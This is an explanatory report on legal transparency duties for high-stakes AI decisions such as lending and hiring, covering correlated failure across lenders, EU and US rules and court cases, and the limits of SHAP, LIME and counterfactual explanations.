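# Transparency requirements for high-stakes AI decisions, and whether they prevent systemic failure

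## What transparency requirements are, and what it means for many systems to fail together

A transparency requirement is a legal duty to disclose, explain, document or record how an organisation uses an AI system in its decisions. Most of these duties concern high-stakes decisions, which seriously affect a person's life or rights, such as whether someone gets credit, a job, public benefits, insurance or medical treatment. Legislators impose them for several reasons, nearly all of which rest on the idea that people can correct an error only if somebody can see it. This reasoning is much less certain when many systems make the same mistake than when only one does.

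Suppose a freelance translator applies for a loan to replace her car. She has never missed a payment, but her clients pay her at irregular intervals, and her bank's AI system gives a low score to anyone with irregular deposits. The bank refuses the loan. It tells her, correctly, that it used an AI system and that irregular income counted most against her. She then applies to every other lender that serves her area. They all use AI systems with the same weakness, and they all refuse her.

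When one lender wrongly refuses a creditworthy person, it makes an ordinary mistake, and a rival can profit by offering the loan. If every lender refuses, that person cannot borrow at all, yet there may be no record of the pattern in any lender's files. Each lender can accurately explain and fully record its own decision without knowing that the others decided the same way. *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), raises the same concern about bank loans. In it, Kathleen Creel of Northeastern University warns that software companies may not know that their products all fail the same people.

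### Who holds the information

Such a refusal usually involves two organisations, which the EU's AI Act calls the provider and the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, while a deployer uses it under its own authority. In the translator's case, each lender is a deployer because it uses the system to make decisions, and the provider may be a software company that sells credit scoring to dozens of lenders. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

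The split matters because neither side can see the whole decision. The provider knows what data went into the model and how it performed in testing, while the lender knows where it set the cut-off score, what else its staff looked at and whether anyone overrode the result. Accuracy figures for a model also can't answer a question such as why an employer rejected a candidate. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) argues that such a question is about a process, which includes the acceptance criteria and the competition from other candidates.

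### Four things that go by the name of transparency

Definitions of transparency tend to be broad. The international standards body ISO (2025), in the final draft of its transparency taxonomy for AI, describes it as the property that stakeholders receive relevant information about a system. Whether a system is transparent then depends on who the stakeholders are and what is relevant to them. Brännström and colleagues define a system as transparent to someone to the degree that its structure provides answers to the questions that person legitimately needs to ask. The same recruitment tool may therefore be transparent to an auditor who asks about equal treatment and opaque to a rejected candidate who asks for reasons. In laws and commentary, the word refers to four different things.

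Notice is the most basic transparency requirement. The deployer tells the translator that it used an AI system in the decision, so the translator knows there is a system to ask about.

An explanation of one decision gives the reasons for it, such as that irregular deposits counted against her and a long repayment history counted for her. With complex models, the reasons commonly come from a post-hoc explanation, which someone generates with a separate method after the model has produced its output. Brännström and colleagues point out that such an explanation can satisfy its reader without any grounding in how the system reached its result.

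Documentation describes the system as a whole, including its purpose, data, accuracy and limits. ISO sorts this information into four levels: the social and environmental setting, the system, the model inside it, and the datasets. Good documentation could warn a lender that the model performs poorly on people without a regular salary, but it contains nothing about the translator herself.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of inputs, model versions, outputs and human actions that lets an investigator reconstruct a decision. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), a catalogue of checks for assessors, calls for tamper-evident logs, in which any later alteration leaves a trace. The translator's audit trail would include her deposits as the model received them, the version of the model that scored her, the score, and the loan officer's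 confirmation of the refusal.

The audiences differ as much as the contents do. Legal systems vary, but the usual pattern is this:

| | Affected person | Deployer's reviewer | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Main recipient | Already knows | Can check that the deployer gave it | Sometimes, through a public register |
| Explanation of one decision | Main recipient, usually in a short form | Main recipient, often alongside the case file | In an investigation | No |
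| Documentation | Rarely | Instructions from the provider | Main recipient of the full file | A summary, where a register exists |
| Audit trail | Rarely, and mostly through a complaint or lawsuit | Own organisation's logs | On request | No |

Other lists of audiences are longer. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, in which IEEE, the engineers' professional body, introduces its standard, adds accident investigators and expert advisers in litigation. The standard sets five levels of transparency for each audience, from minimal to stringent.

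Access to information is of little use to people who cannot interpret it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a paper on the registers where public bodies list their algorithms, cites a review by Meijer for the point that transparency may contribute to accountability "when there are actors capable of processing the ...". Few borrowers could use a description of a dataset, but a consumer group or a newspaper might be able to, and could then act for many borrowers at once.

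All four kinds normally concern one decision or one system. The translator's trouble lies in how several systems relate to each other.

### Correlated failure and monoculture

Correlated failure means that several systems make errors together more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, those candidates get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, every candidate still has at least two companies willing to hire them. Each company's error rate is 20% either way, so an inspector who checked the companies one at a time could not tell the two situations apart. Independent errors would fall in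 between, with each candidate having a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of being rejected by all three.

Algorithmic monoculture is a commonly suspected cause of many systems failing together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a large number of decision-makers depending on one algorithm or on several that closely resemble each other. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole field of one crop. Monoculture can be total, with several employers running the same model, or partial, with one vendor building a separate but similar model for each employer. Systems from unrelated suppliers can also fail together, for reasons such as common training data, so a lender can share its rivals' failures even if it buys from a different company.

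### Two forms of systemic failure

Systemic failure is harm caused by many systems failing together. They may all fail the same person or all fail at the same moment.

Toups and colleagues reserve the phrase "systemic failure" for cases where every available system gets the same person wrong. They single out these cases because getting one acceptance instead of none typically matters much more than getting two instead of one. Someone misjudged by one bank can try another, and a patient can seek a second opinion, but neither option helps a person whom every bank or every doctor misjudges. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) had earlier introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the broader pattern in which particular individuals or groups get negative outcomes from every decision-maker.

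Systemic rejection is a narrower term and is easier to count. It means that every decision-maker a person applied to rejected them. Those rejections need not be errors. If the translator could not have repaid, all the lenders would have been right to reject her. Calling her case a systemic failure requires knowing that she would have repaid, and lenders seldom find that out about people they turn away.

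Researchers disagree about how much exclusion a shared algorithm adds. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm can be the top choice at the next, because the first firm has already taken its favourite. The paper concedes that if every firm instead accepts anyone above a fixed score, a variety of algorithms produces more acceptances in total. Consumer lending looks closer to this second case, because a bank does not usually have a fixed number of loans to make. The objection therefore has less force against the translator's complaint than against a job-seeker's.

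When systems fail at the same moment, the people harmed may have nothing else in common. Suppose a provider issues a faulty update to a model that forty lenders use, and all forty begin refusing ordinary applicants that day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a fault in a general-purpose model can spread to all the applications that rely on it, across several sectors at once. An update is only one possible trigger. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) discusses a shared algorithm meeting adverse conditions, and quotes the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale on credit assessment methods that had converged and then failed when the economy changed.

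*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, distinguishes these triggers. A model that many firms depend on is a single point of failure. Correlation is when one outside event harms separate deployments, as a recession might harm unrelated credit models. The proposal reserves "systemic" for harm that arises from interactions among agents, while the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Both uses differ from systemic failure in the sense of many decision systems failing together.

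The two forms also differ in how easy they are to notice. A sudden common fault tends to be conspicuous because refusals jump at every lender on the same day, although each lender may at first think the problem is its own. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which discusses financial firms in the United Kingdom, observes that a firm cannot see this kind of shared dependency from its own position or remove it with its own controls. Failure on the same person can go on for years without any jump in refusals, because every lender's overall error rate stays the same while the errors keep affecting the same people.

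### Five steps from a record to a prevented harm

Disclosure alone prevents nothing. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, reviewed public disclosure policies on matters such as restaurant hygiene and toxic pollution, and found that the effective ones complete a demanding "action cycle". People have to notice and understand the information and let it change their choices, and the company has to notice the change and respond in a way that serves the policy. Many policies break down somewhere along the way. A high-stakes AI decision needs a comparable chain, with five steps:

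1. Someone records the information. A log without the model version or the original deposits leaves an investigator with nothing to find.
2. Someone reads it. The most complete audit trail is useless if no reviewer opens it.
3. The reader recognises the fault. Irregular income sounds like a respectable reason to refuse a loan, and a busy loan officer may well accept it.
4. The reader has the power to act. A loan officer may be free to approve this one loan and still have no say over the model. The translator has no say over either.
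5. The reader acts in time. A correction in November does not help someone who needed the car in March.

Any of the steps can fail, and success at the others does not make up for it. The later sections test each step against the evidence.

Disclosure can work without the full chain if organisations change their behaviour before anyone reacts. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies, once they had to disclose toxic pollution, began to cut it before the public or the press had reacted. A provider that expects scrutiny might likewise test its model on freelancers before selling it. Anticipating scrutiny can also do harm. For example, hospitals that must report some aspects of patient safety may let the unreported ones get worse.

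A single loan officer can end the translator's exclusion by seeing that her irregular deposits are harmless and approving the loan, even without knowing that other lenders refused her. But the flaw stays in all the other systems, and the next freelancer encounters it. Removing it takes records from more than one lender, so that somebody can recognise that the separate refusals have a common source, and some authority over the provider. The difficulty with the faulty Monday update is speed, because by the time forty lenders have each investigated their own rise in refusals, Monday's applicants have already received their decisions.

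## Why governments require transparency, and what the rules say

Governments offer four main arguments for transparency requirements. People can contest a decision only if they know the reasons for it. Investigators can trace a fault only if somebody kept a record. Regulators can supervise only the systems they know about. Organisations that expect exposure have a reason to be careful. Legislators have written rules for all four purposes, though some of the most ambitious do not apply yet.

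### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error or fraud. Not having Dutch nationality raised a claimant's score. Officials reviewed high-scoring claims, but a 2021 Amnesty International investigation found that the officials received no information about why the model had picked them. When the authority found a fault, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out.

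The authority harmed tens of thousands of families in this way. A parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020, the government resigned the next month, and the data protection regulator later fined the authority for its discriminatory use of nationality. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), a legal analysis of credit scoring, describes Dutch officials who relied on algorithmic results because "computer said so" and had no way to examine them further.

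Opacity was only one of the causes. Officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake because they read the statute harshly, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Explaining the risk score would not have changed it. But secrecy prolonged the injustice, because each family could believe that it alone had made a mistake, and lawyers, journalists and members of parliament took years to establish a pattern. The parents also had no other authority to turn to, so one flawed process could do to them what only a whole market of lenders could do to the translator.

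### Contesting a decision

The case for a right to an explanation starts with situations in which an organisation has a fact wrong and only the affected person can correct it. For example, a parent who learns that a signature is missing can supply it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can insist on human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, so scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR created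 a right to one. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many of them doubted such a right would be effective, partly because it would not cover decisions that were only partly automated. An earlier EU provision on automated decisions had rarely been applied in practice.

The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. A bank can buy a score from an agency, have an employee sign the refusal and claim that a person decided, while the agency claims that it only calculated a number. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The ruling is especially useful where many lenders use the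 same agency, because it places the duty to explain on the organisation whose mistakes would affect them all. The court left open how much the agency must reveal, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out.

The CJEU gave an answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman known as CK a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. CK asked how the agency had reached that result. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not explain the refusal.

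The Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, which must cover both how the mechanism works and why it produced the result in their case. The agency must describe, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. An Austrian court had ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, more than five years earlier, but the agency had given her no further information.

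Dun & Bradstreet's defence was trade secrecy, which has some merit because a competitor could copy a published scoring formula, and an agency that cannot protect its work has less reason to improve it. The Court ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure in camera, meaning behind closed doors. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a company has a secret to protect.

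The same procedure helps verify explanations, which recipients otherwise have to take on trust. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to have the formula and a list of other scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could have used the list to check whether the agency was telling the truth, but she would also have seen information about strangers. An authority can make the comparison for her without exposing anyone else's finances.

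Newer EU rules cover more decisions. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. Górski notes that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's, and an employee's signature on the refusal no longer exempts the case. Because it is a directive, borrowers depend on their own country passing a law to implement it.

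Article 86 of the AI Act extends a similar right beyond credit. It covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used in hiring, education, public benefits and migration. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a deployer that bases a seriously adverse decision on such a system's output must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the right, so Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring. It mainly helps people such as job applicants and benefit claimants when a recruiter or official makes the final decision and the GDPR's stricter test would exclude them.

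The United States adopted a comparable rule for credit half a century ago. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, generally within 30 days. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the key factors behind the score. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator advised lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse vague reasons. A later administration can withdraw such advice, but only Congress can repeal the statutory duty. American notices can still contain very little detail. Official commentary on the rules lets a lender write "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

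Other countries' privacy laws may offer less than that. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and how it is processed, but not to any information about a decision.

A company can formally comply with these laws while the borrower learns nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". The paper cites research in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of standard explanation methods. Before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an appeal court in Amsterdam and an administrative court in Austria required companies to disclose only the weight that a system gives each factor across all its cases. Average weights can mislead, because a model may put half its weight on income overall but refuse a particular applicant because of credit history.

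Górski proposes requiring a justification as well as an explanation. The translator's lender would have to defend irregular deposits as a good reason to refuse a loan, not just report that the model counts them against her. This is a promising way to address faults that lenders share, because any lender without evidence about how freelancers repay would struggle to justify the refusal. The CJEU's standard only requires an agency to describe its principles, so an agency with bad principles can comply by describing them accurately.

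### The AI Act's delay, and whether Article 86 works yet

Most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed duties include telling people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

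Whether the postponement affects Article 86 is less clear. It covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, which sets the start dates, leaves Chapter IX with its original date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also describes the deferral as limited to Chapter III. On paper, then, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

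Probably no one can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act before December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A claimant might argue that Article 86 doesn't need Article 6 because it refers directly to Annex III, but Article 111(2) would be harder to get around. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every hiring tool in use today is already on the market, so the exemption would cover its operator unless the tool changes in that way. For now, an applicant rejected by a fully automated tool has a better chance under the GDPR, and an applicant rejected by a recruiter on a tool's advice may have no right to an explanation under either law.

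The exemption continues after 2027. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers have no such final date. A flawed model that many employers already share could therefore stay exempt until someone redesigns it. How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend largely on whether regulators treat routine retraining as a significant change.

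The GDPR rights may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR alongside those to the AI Act, and Freshfields expects an agreement on the GDPR package in the first half of 2027 (*EU AI Act unpacked #34*, 2026).

### Tracing a fault

CK knew that something had gone wrong, but people need records to find out what. The AI Act therefore requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Before selling a system, providers must write technical documentation, which they must keep for ten years. They must also give deployers instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known limits. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, although banks can follow the record-keeping rules of financial law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended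 wording. All these duties have been postponed until December 2027 or August 2028.

Six months is a short time for an error that emerges slowly. The translator might need longer than that just to apply to several lenders and suspect that they had something in common. A new Colorado law sets a minimum of three years, but only for the records a company needs to show that it has complied. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must also notify deployers of material updates to a system. If forty lenders began refusing ordinary applicants on the same day, such a notice would give each lender a reason to suspect the update before suspecting its own data.

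American health care has a more specialised documentation rule. Since January 2025, federal certification of electronic health record software has required developers to show clinicians the "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply. These include what data went into a tool, how the developer tested it for fairness and where it should not be used. A doctor could learn from them that a sepsis alert had never been tested on children. In December 2025 the office that wrote the rule proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulation package. The repeal may since have become final, so hospitals that rely on the disclosures have reason to check.

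Privacy is the main principled objection to keeping more records. A complete log of credit decisions is also a detailed archive of people's finances, which a thief could steal or a company could use for another purpose. Data protection law pushes organisations to delete data they no longer need, even though it could later help trace faults. Limiting how long records are kept and who can see them reduces this conflict when a single company is investigating its own system.

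The conflict is greater when the fault involves several companies. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, lets providers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may not pass that data to other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These safeguards are sensible protections for the people concerned, but they also prevent two lenders from combining their data under Article 4a and discovering that both are refusing the same members of a minority.

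### Supervising from outside

A regulator can examine a system before anyone has reported a problem, and it can demand material that no company would send to a customer. Under the AI Act, national enforcement bodies called market surveillance authorities can obtain a provider's technical documentation and, in some circumstances, its source code. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can request documents through these authorities.

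Providers must also enter high-risk systems in an EU database, much of which is open to the public. The Commission proposed exempting providers who judge their own system not to be high-risk, even though its use is on the law's high-risk list. Freshfields reports that negotiators dropped the proposal, although these providers will have to submit less information.

The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the registration requirement, which is in Section 5 of Chapter III. But like Article 86, the requirement depends on the postponed classification rules and has little practical effect until they apply. Even then, public authorities must register their use of a system but private deployers need not, so the database entry for a credit-scoring product will not show which banks use it.

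Companies object chiefly to the cost, and the EU largely accepted their argument when it delayed the rules. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, and warns that keeping the 2026 date risked significantly increasing implementation costs. Smaller firms may use a simplified form of documentation. The cost argument is weaker for a widely sold product. The provider writes the main file once and every deployer can use it, so the cost per decision is small for the systems whose faults could affect the most people. The burden is heavier for a small firm that sells a specialised tool to three clients.

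The weaker point at present is the shortage of supervisors, because a bank's documentation is of little use in a country where no authority is ready to ask for it. Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written after the amending law appeared in July 2026, lists only five countries that had fully notified the Commission of their contact points: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Notifications from Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were provisional.

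Consumer groups could do some of this work. Since 27 July 2026 they have been able to bring collective actions for breaches of the AI Act, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Of the routes in EU law, this comes closest to addressing the translator's problem, because a group that represents many borrowers can compare their refusals. But these groups will have few breaches to sue over in this area until the high-risk duties begin.

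### Deterring carelessness

The deterrence argument relies on an effect that Weil and colleagues saw at some chemical companies, which cut their pollution before anyone had reacted to the figures. Similarly, a developer has to look for a system's limitations in order to list them, and a lender that must give reasons for refusing a loan may notice that one of the reasons is absurd.

Disclosing the criteria also lets applicants exploit them. Suppose a lender reveals that irregular deposits lower an applicant's score. The translator could ask a relative to collect her fees and pay them into her account in equal monthly amounts. Her score would rise without any change in her ability to repay. Lenders call this gaming and cite it as a reason for keeping their criteria secret.

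The problem is more serious for some criteria than for others. If an applicant pays off a debt to improve her score, the lender benefits too. A criterion as easy to manipulate as the timing of deposits was probably poor evidence anyway, and the lender is better off knowing that. Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud control, where a published list of warning signs would show fraudsters what to avoid. Article 86 allows national law to make exceptions. But the Dutch case shows how easily an authority can misuse this argument. Concealing the use of nationality as a factor did nothing to catch fraud, because no fraudster would have changed nationality to pass a benefits check.

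A more fundamental criticism is that legislators adopt disclosure rules instead of rules against the harm itself. Colorado is the clearest example. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed risk-management programmes and regular impact assessments. The legislature delayed the law, and on 14 May 2026, before its main duties began, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

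The replacement mostly requires notice, explanation and record-keeping. It applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences decisions about things such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers must give deployers documentation on a tool's intended uses, types of training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with such a tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe its role in plain language. People can correct factual errors in their data and request a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix any violation that can still be fixed.

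A lender covered by this law could describe its model accurately, refuse the translator, have an employee review and confirm the refusal, and owe her nothing more. Companies remain liable under existing discrimination law, which protects people who are refused because of race or sex. SB 26-189 also sets out how courts should divide the fault between developer and deployer, and the records it requires could help a claimant prove a case. But freelancers are not a protected group, so this liability does little for them. The 2024 law would have done little for them either, because it was also about discrimination. Colorado did give up the duty to look for harm before anyone complained, and a faulty model is easiest to fix at that stage, before dozens of lenders depend on it.

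California requires both disclosure to individuals and risk assessments. Under regulations that its privacy agency adopted in 2025, businesses must notify people before using automated technology for a significant decision and explain on request how it reached the outcome. In some cases people can opt out. The notice, explanation and opt-out rules take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover fewer decisions than Colorado's rules because they apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company is exempt from them if a human reviewer understands the output, considers other information and has authority to change the result. A rejected job candidate might therefore be owed an explanation in Colorado but not in California, because in Colorado the tool need only have materially influenced the recruiter.

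### The main rules and their dates

| Rule | Duty | Main beneficiary | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Explain solely automated decisions on request; usually allow human review and challenge | Affected person | Since May 2018; amendments under negotiation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Explain and review credit assessments that involve automated processing | Borrower | 20 November 2026 |
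| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Affected person | Formally 2 August 2026; probably unusable before 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, logs and documentation | Record events; keep technical files; instruct deployers | Regulators and deployers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| AI Act, registration | Enter systems in the EU database | Regulators and public | Formally 2 August 2026; depends on classification rules that start later |
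| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Give specific reasons for refusing credit | Borrower | Since the 1970s |
| US certification rule for health record software | Show the source attributes of predictive tools | Clinicians | Since January 2025; repeal proposed December 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Give notice; describe the tool's role within 30 days; allow correction and human review; keep records for three years | Affected person and attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
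| California automated-decision regulations | Give notice before use; explain on request; allow some opt-outs | Affected person | 1 January 2027 |

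## Explaining a single decision: how the methods work and what they miss

A lender that must give reasons for refusing a loan may struggle to find them, because its scoring model may combine hundreds of inputs in thousands of small calculations that nobody at the bank can read as reasons. The lender usually bases the refusal letter on a post-hoc explanation. Most of these are either feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to the decision, or counterfactual explanations, which describe what different inputs would have changed it. Both can describe a model accurately without showing the applicant whether the refusal was a mistake.

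### Dividing the blame between inputs

The best-known feature attribution method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In lending, the model's inputs take the place of the players, and the formula divides among them the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output.

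Suppose a lender's model uses only two inputs, income and missed payments, to calculate an applicant's chance of approval. The average across all applicants is 0.60 and one applicant gets 0.10, so the method has to divide a gap of −0.50 between the two inputs. To do that, it estimates what the model would produce from just one of her inputs. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software keeps one input fixed, fills in the other with values from other applicants and averages the results. The average is 0.50 when it keeps her income and 0.40 when it keeps her missed payments.

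The effect of adding an input depends on what the file already contains. Shapley's answer is to try every order and take the average:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 |
| Missed payments first | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.30 |

The general formula for the share of input *i*, out of *n* inputs, is:

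φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With two inputs, this proportion is always one half, which gives the averages in the table. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets, so software often estimates the shares from a sample.

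The shares add up to the gap, and the lender can truthfully write that missed payments counted most. But the shares don't show how the inputs work together. Income alone lowers the applicant's chance by 0.10, and missed payments alone lower it by 0.20. The remaining 0.20 comes only from the combination, and the formula splits it equally. In a second model, income alone could lower her chance by 0.20 and missed payments alone by 0.30, with both together still leaving her at 0.10. The combination would then add nothing, but the shares would again be −0.20 and −0.30. If the lender replaced her payment record with those of other applicants, her average chance would rise to 0.50 under the first model and only 0.40 under the second. She could not tell from her letter which model the lender had used.

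Now suppose the applicant is the translator, who has never missed a payment, and the lender has put another woman's record in her file by mistake. The model receives the same inputs as before, so all four averages and the shares of −0.20 and −0.30 stay the same. The calculation doesn't depend on whether she really missed a payment or would repay the loan, so the explanation shows how the model treated her file but not whether the decision was right.

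The translator would spot this mistake because she knows her own payment history. If the lender had instead recorded half her income, her letter would give low income as the reason, and a freelancer coming off a slow year might believe it.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation gives different values for one or more inputs that would have changed the result, with everything else the same, and does not describe the model's calculations. Ideally it changes as little as possible. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000.

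To find a counterfactual explanation, software makes altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on them and keeps the approved copy that is closest to the original. The lender can do this without revealing any formula. The CJEU suggested something similar, that an agency might tell people how far different data would have changed their result.

Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal. Suppose a lender scores applicants by their income in thousands of pounds, subtracts 5 for each missed payment and approves anyone who reaches 30. An applicant with £30,000 and three missed payments scores 15. The lender would have approved her if she had earned £45,000, if she had missed no payments, or if she had earned £35,000 and missed only one. Which of these is the smallest change depends on how the explanation software weighs £1,000 of income against one missed payment, and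 no fact about lending determines that weighting. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that offering several counterfactuals will often be more helpful, with attention to what the person can realistically change.

Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what to change, often ignore how one input affects another, as Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Someone who earns more will probably save more too, so the change the software describes may never occur on its own.

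Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would also help people contest decisions. But they acknowledged that a counterfactual shows only which factors a system's decision depends on, and that this dependence may not reflect reality. They compared this to trusting someone for being a Capricorn. A different birthday would change that opinion, but this is not evidence that Capricorns are trustworthy.

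### Disagreement and instability

Two attribution methods can explain the same refusal differently even when both work correctly. LIME, another popular method, makes slightly altered copies of an applicant's file, runs the model on them and fits a straight-line formula to the results. Suppose a model treats any number of missed payments above two the same way, and an applicant has missed five. Changing five to four or six makes no difference, so LIME gives missed payments a weight near zero. SHAP compares her with applicants in general, most of whom have missed none, so it attributes much of the refusal to missed payments. A refusal letter based on SHAP would list missed payments first, while one based on LIME would leave them out.

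An explanation also depends on the comparison group. The translator's deposits look irregular beside those of salaried employees but ordinary beside those of other freelancers. A method called Integrated Gradients tracks how a model's output changes as the input moves from a reference file to the real one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) found that the choice of reference file strongly affected the method's results, and they saw no way to know in advance which choice was right for a task.

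Explanations can also change when the decision does not. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, cites research from 2018 in which tiny changes to an input produced very different explanations of the same prediction. Leonelli attributes this to approximating a complicated formula with a simple one. Where a model's output curves sharply, the straight line that fits best at one point may fit badly a short distance away. Leonelli considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases worse than none. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a model may really treat two similar applicants differently, and then their explanations ought to differ. But an applicant who receives only one letter can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is responsible for what it says.

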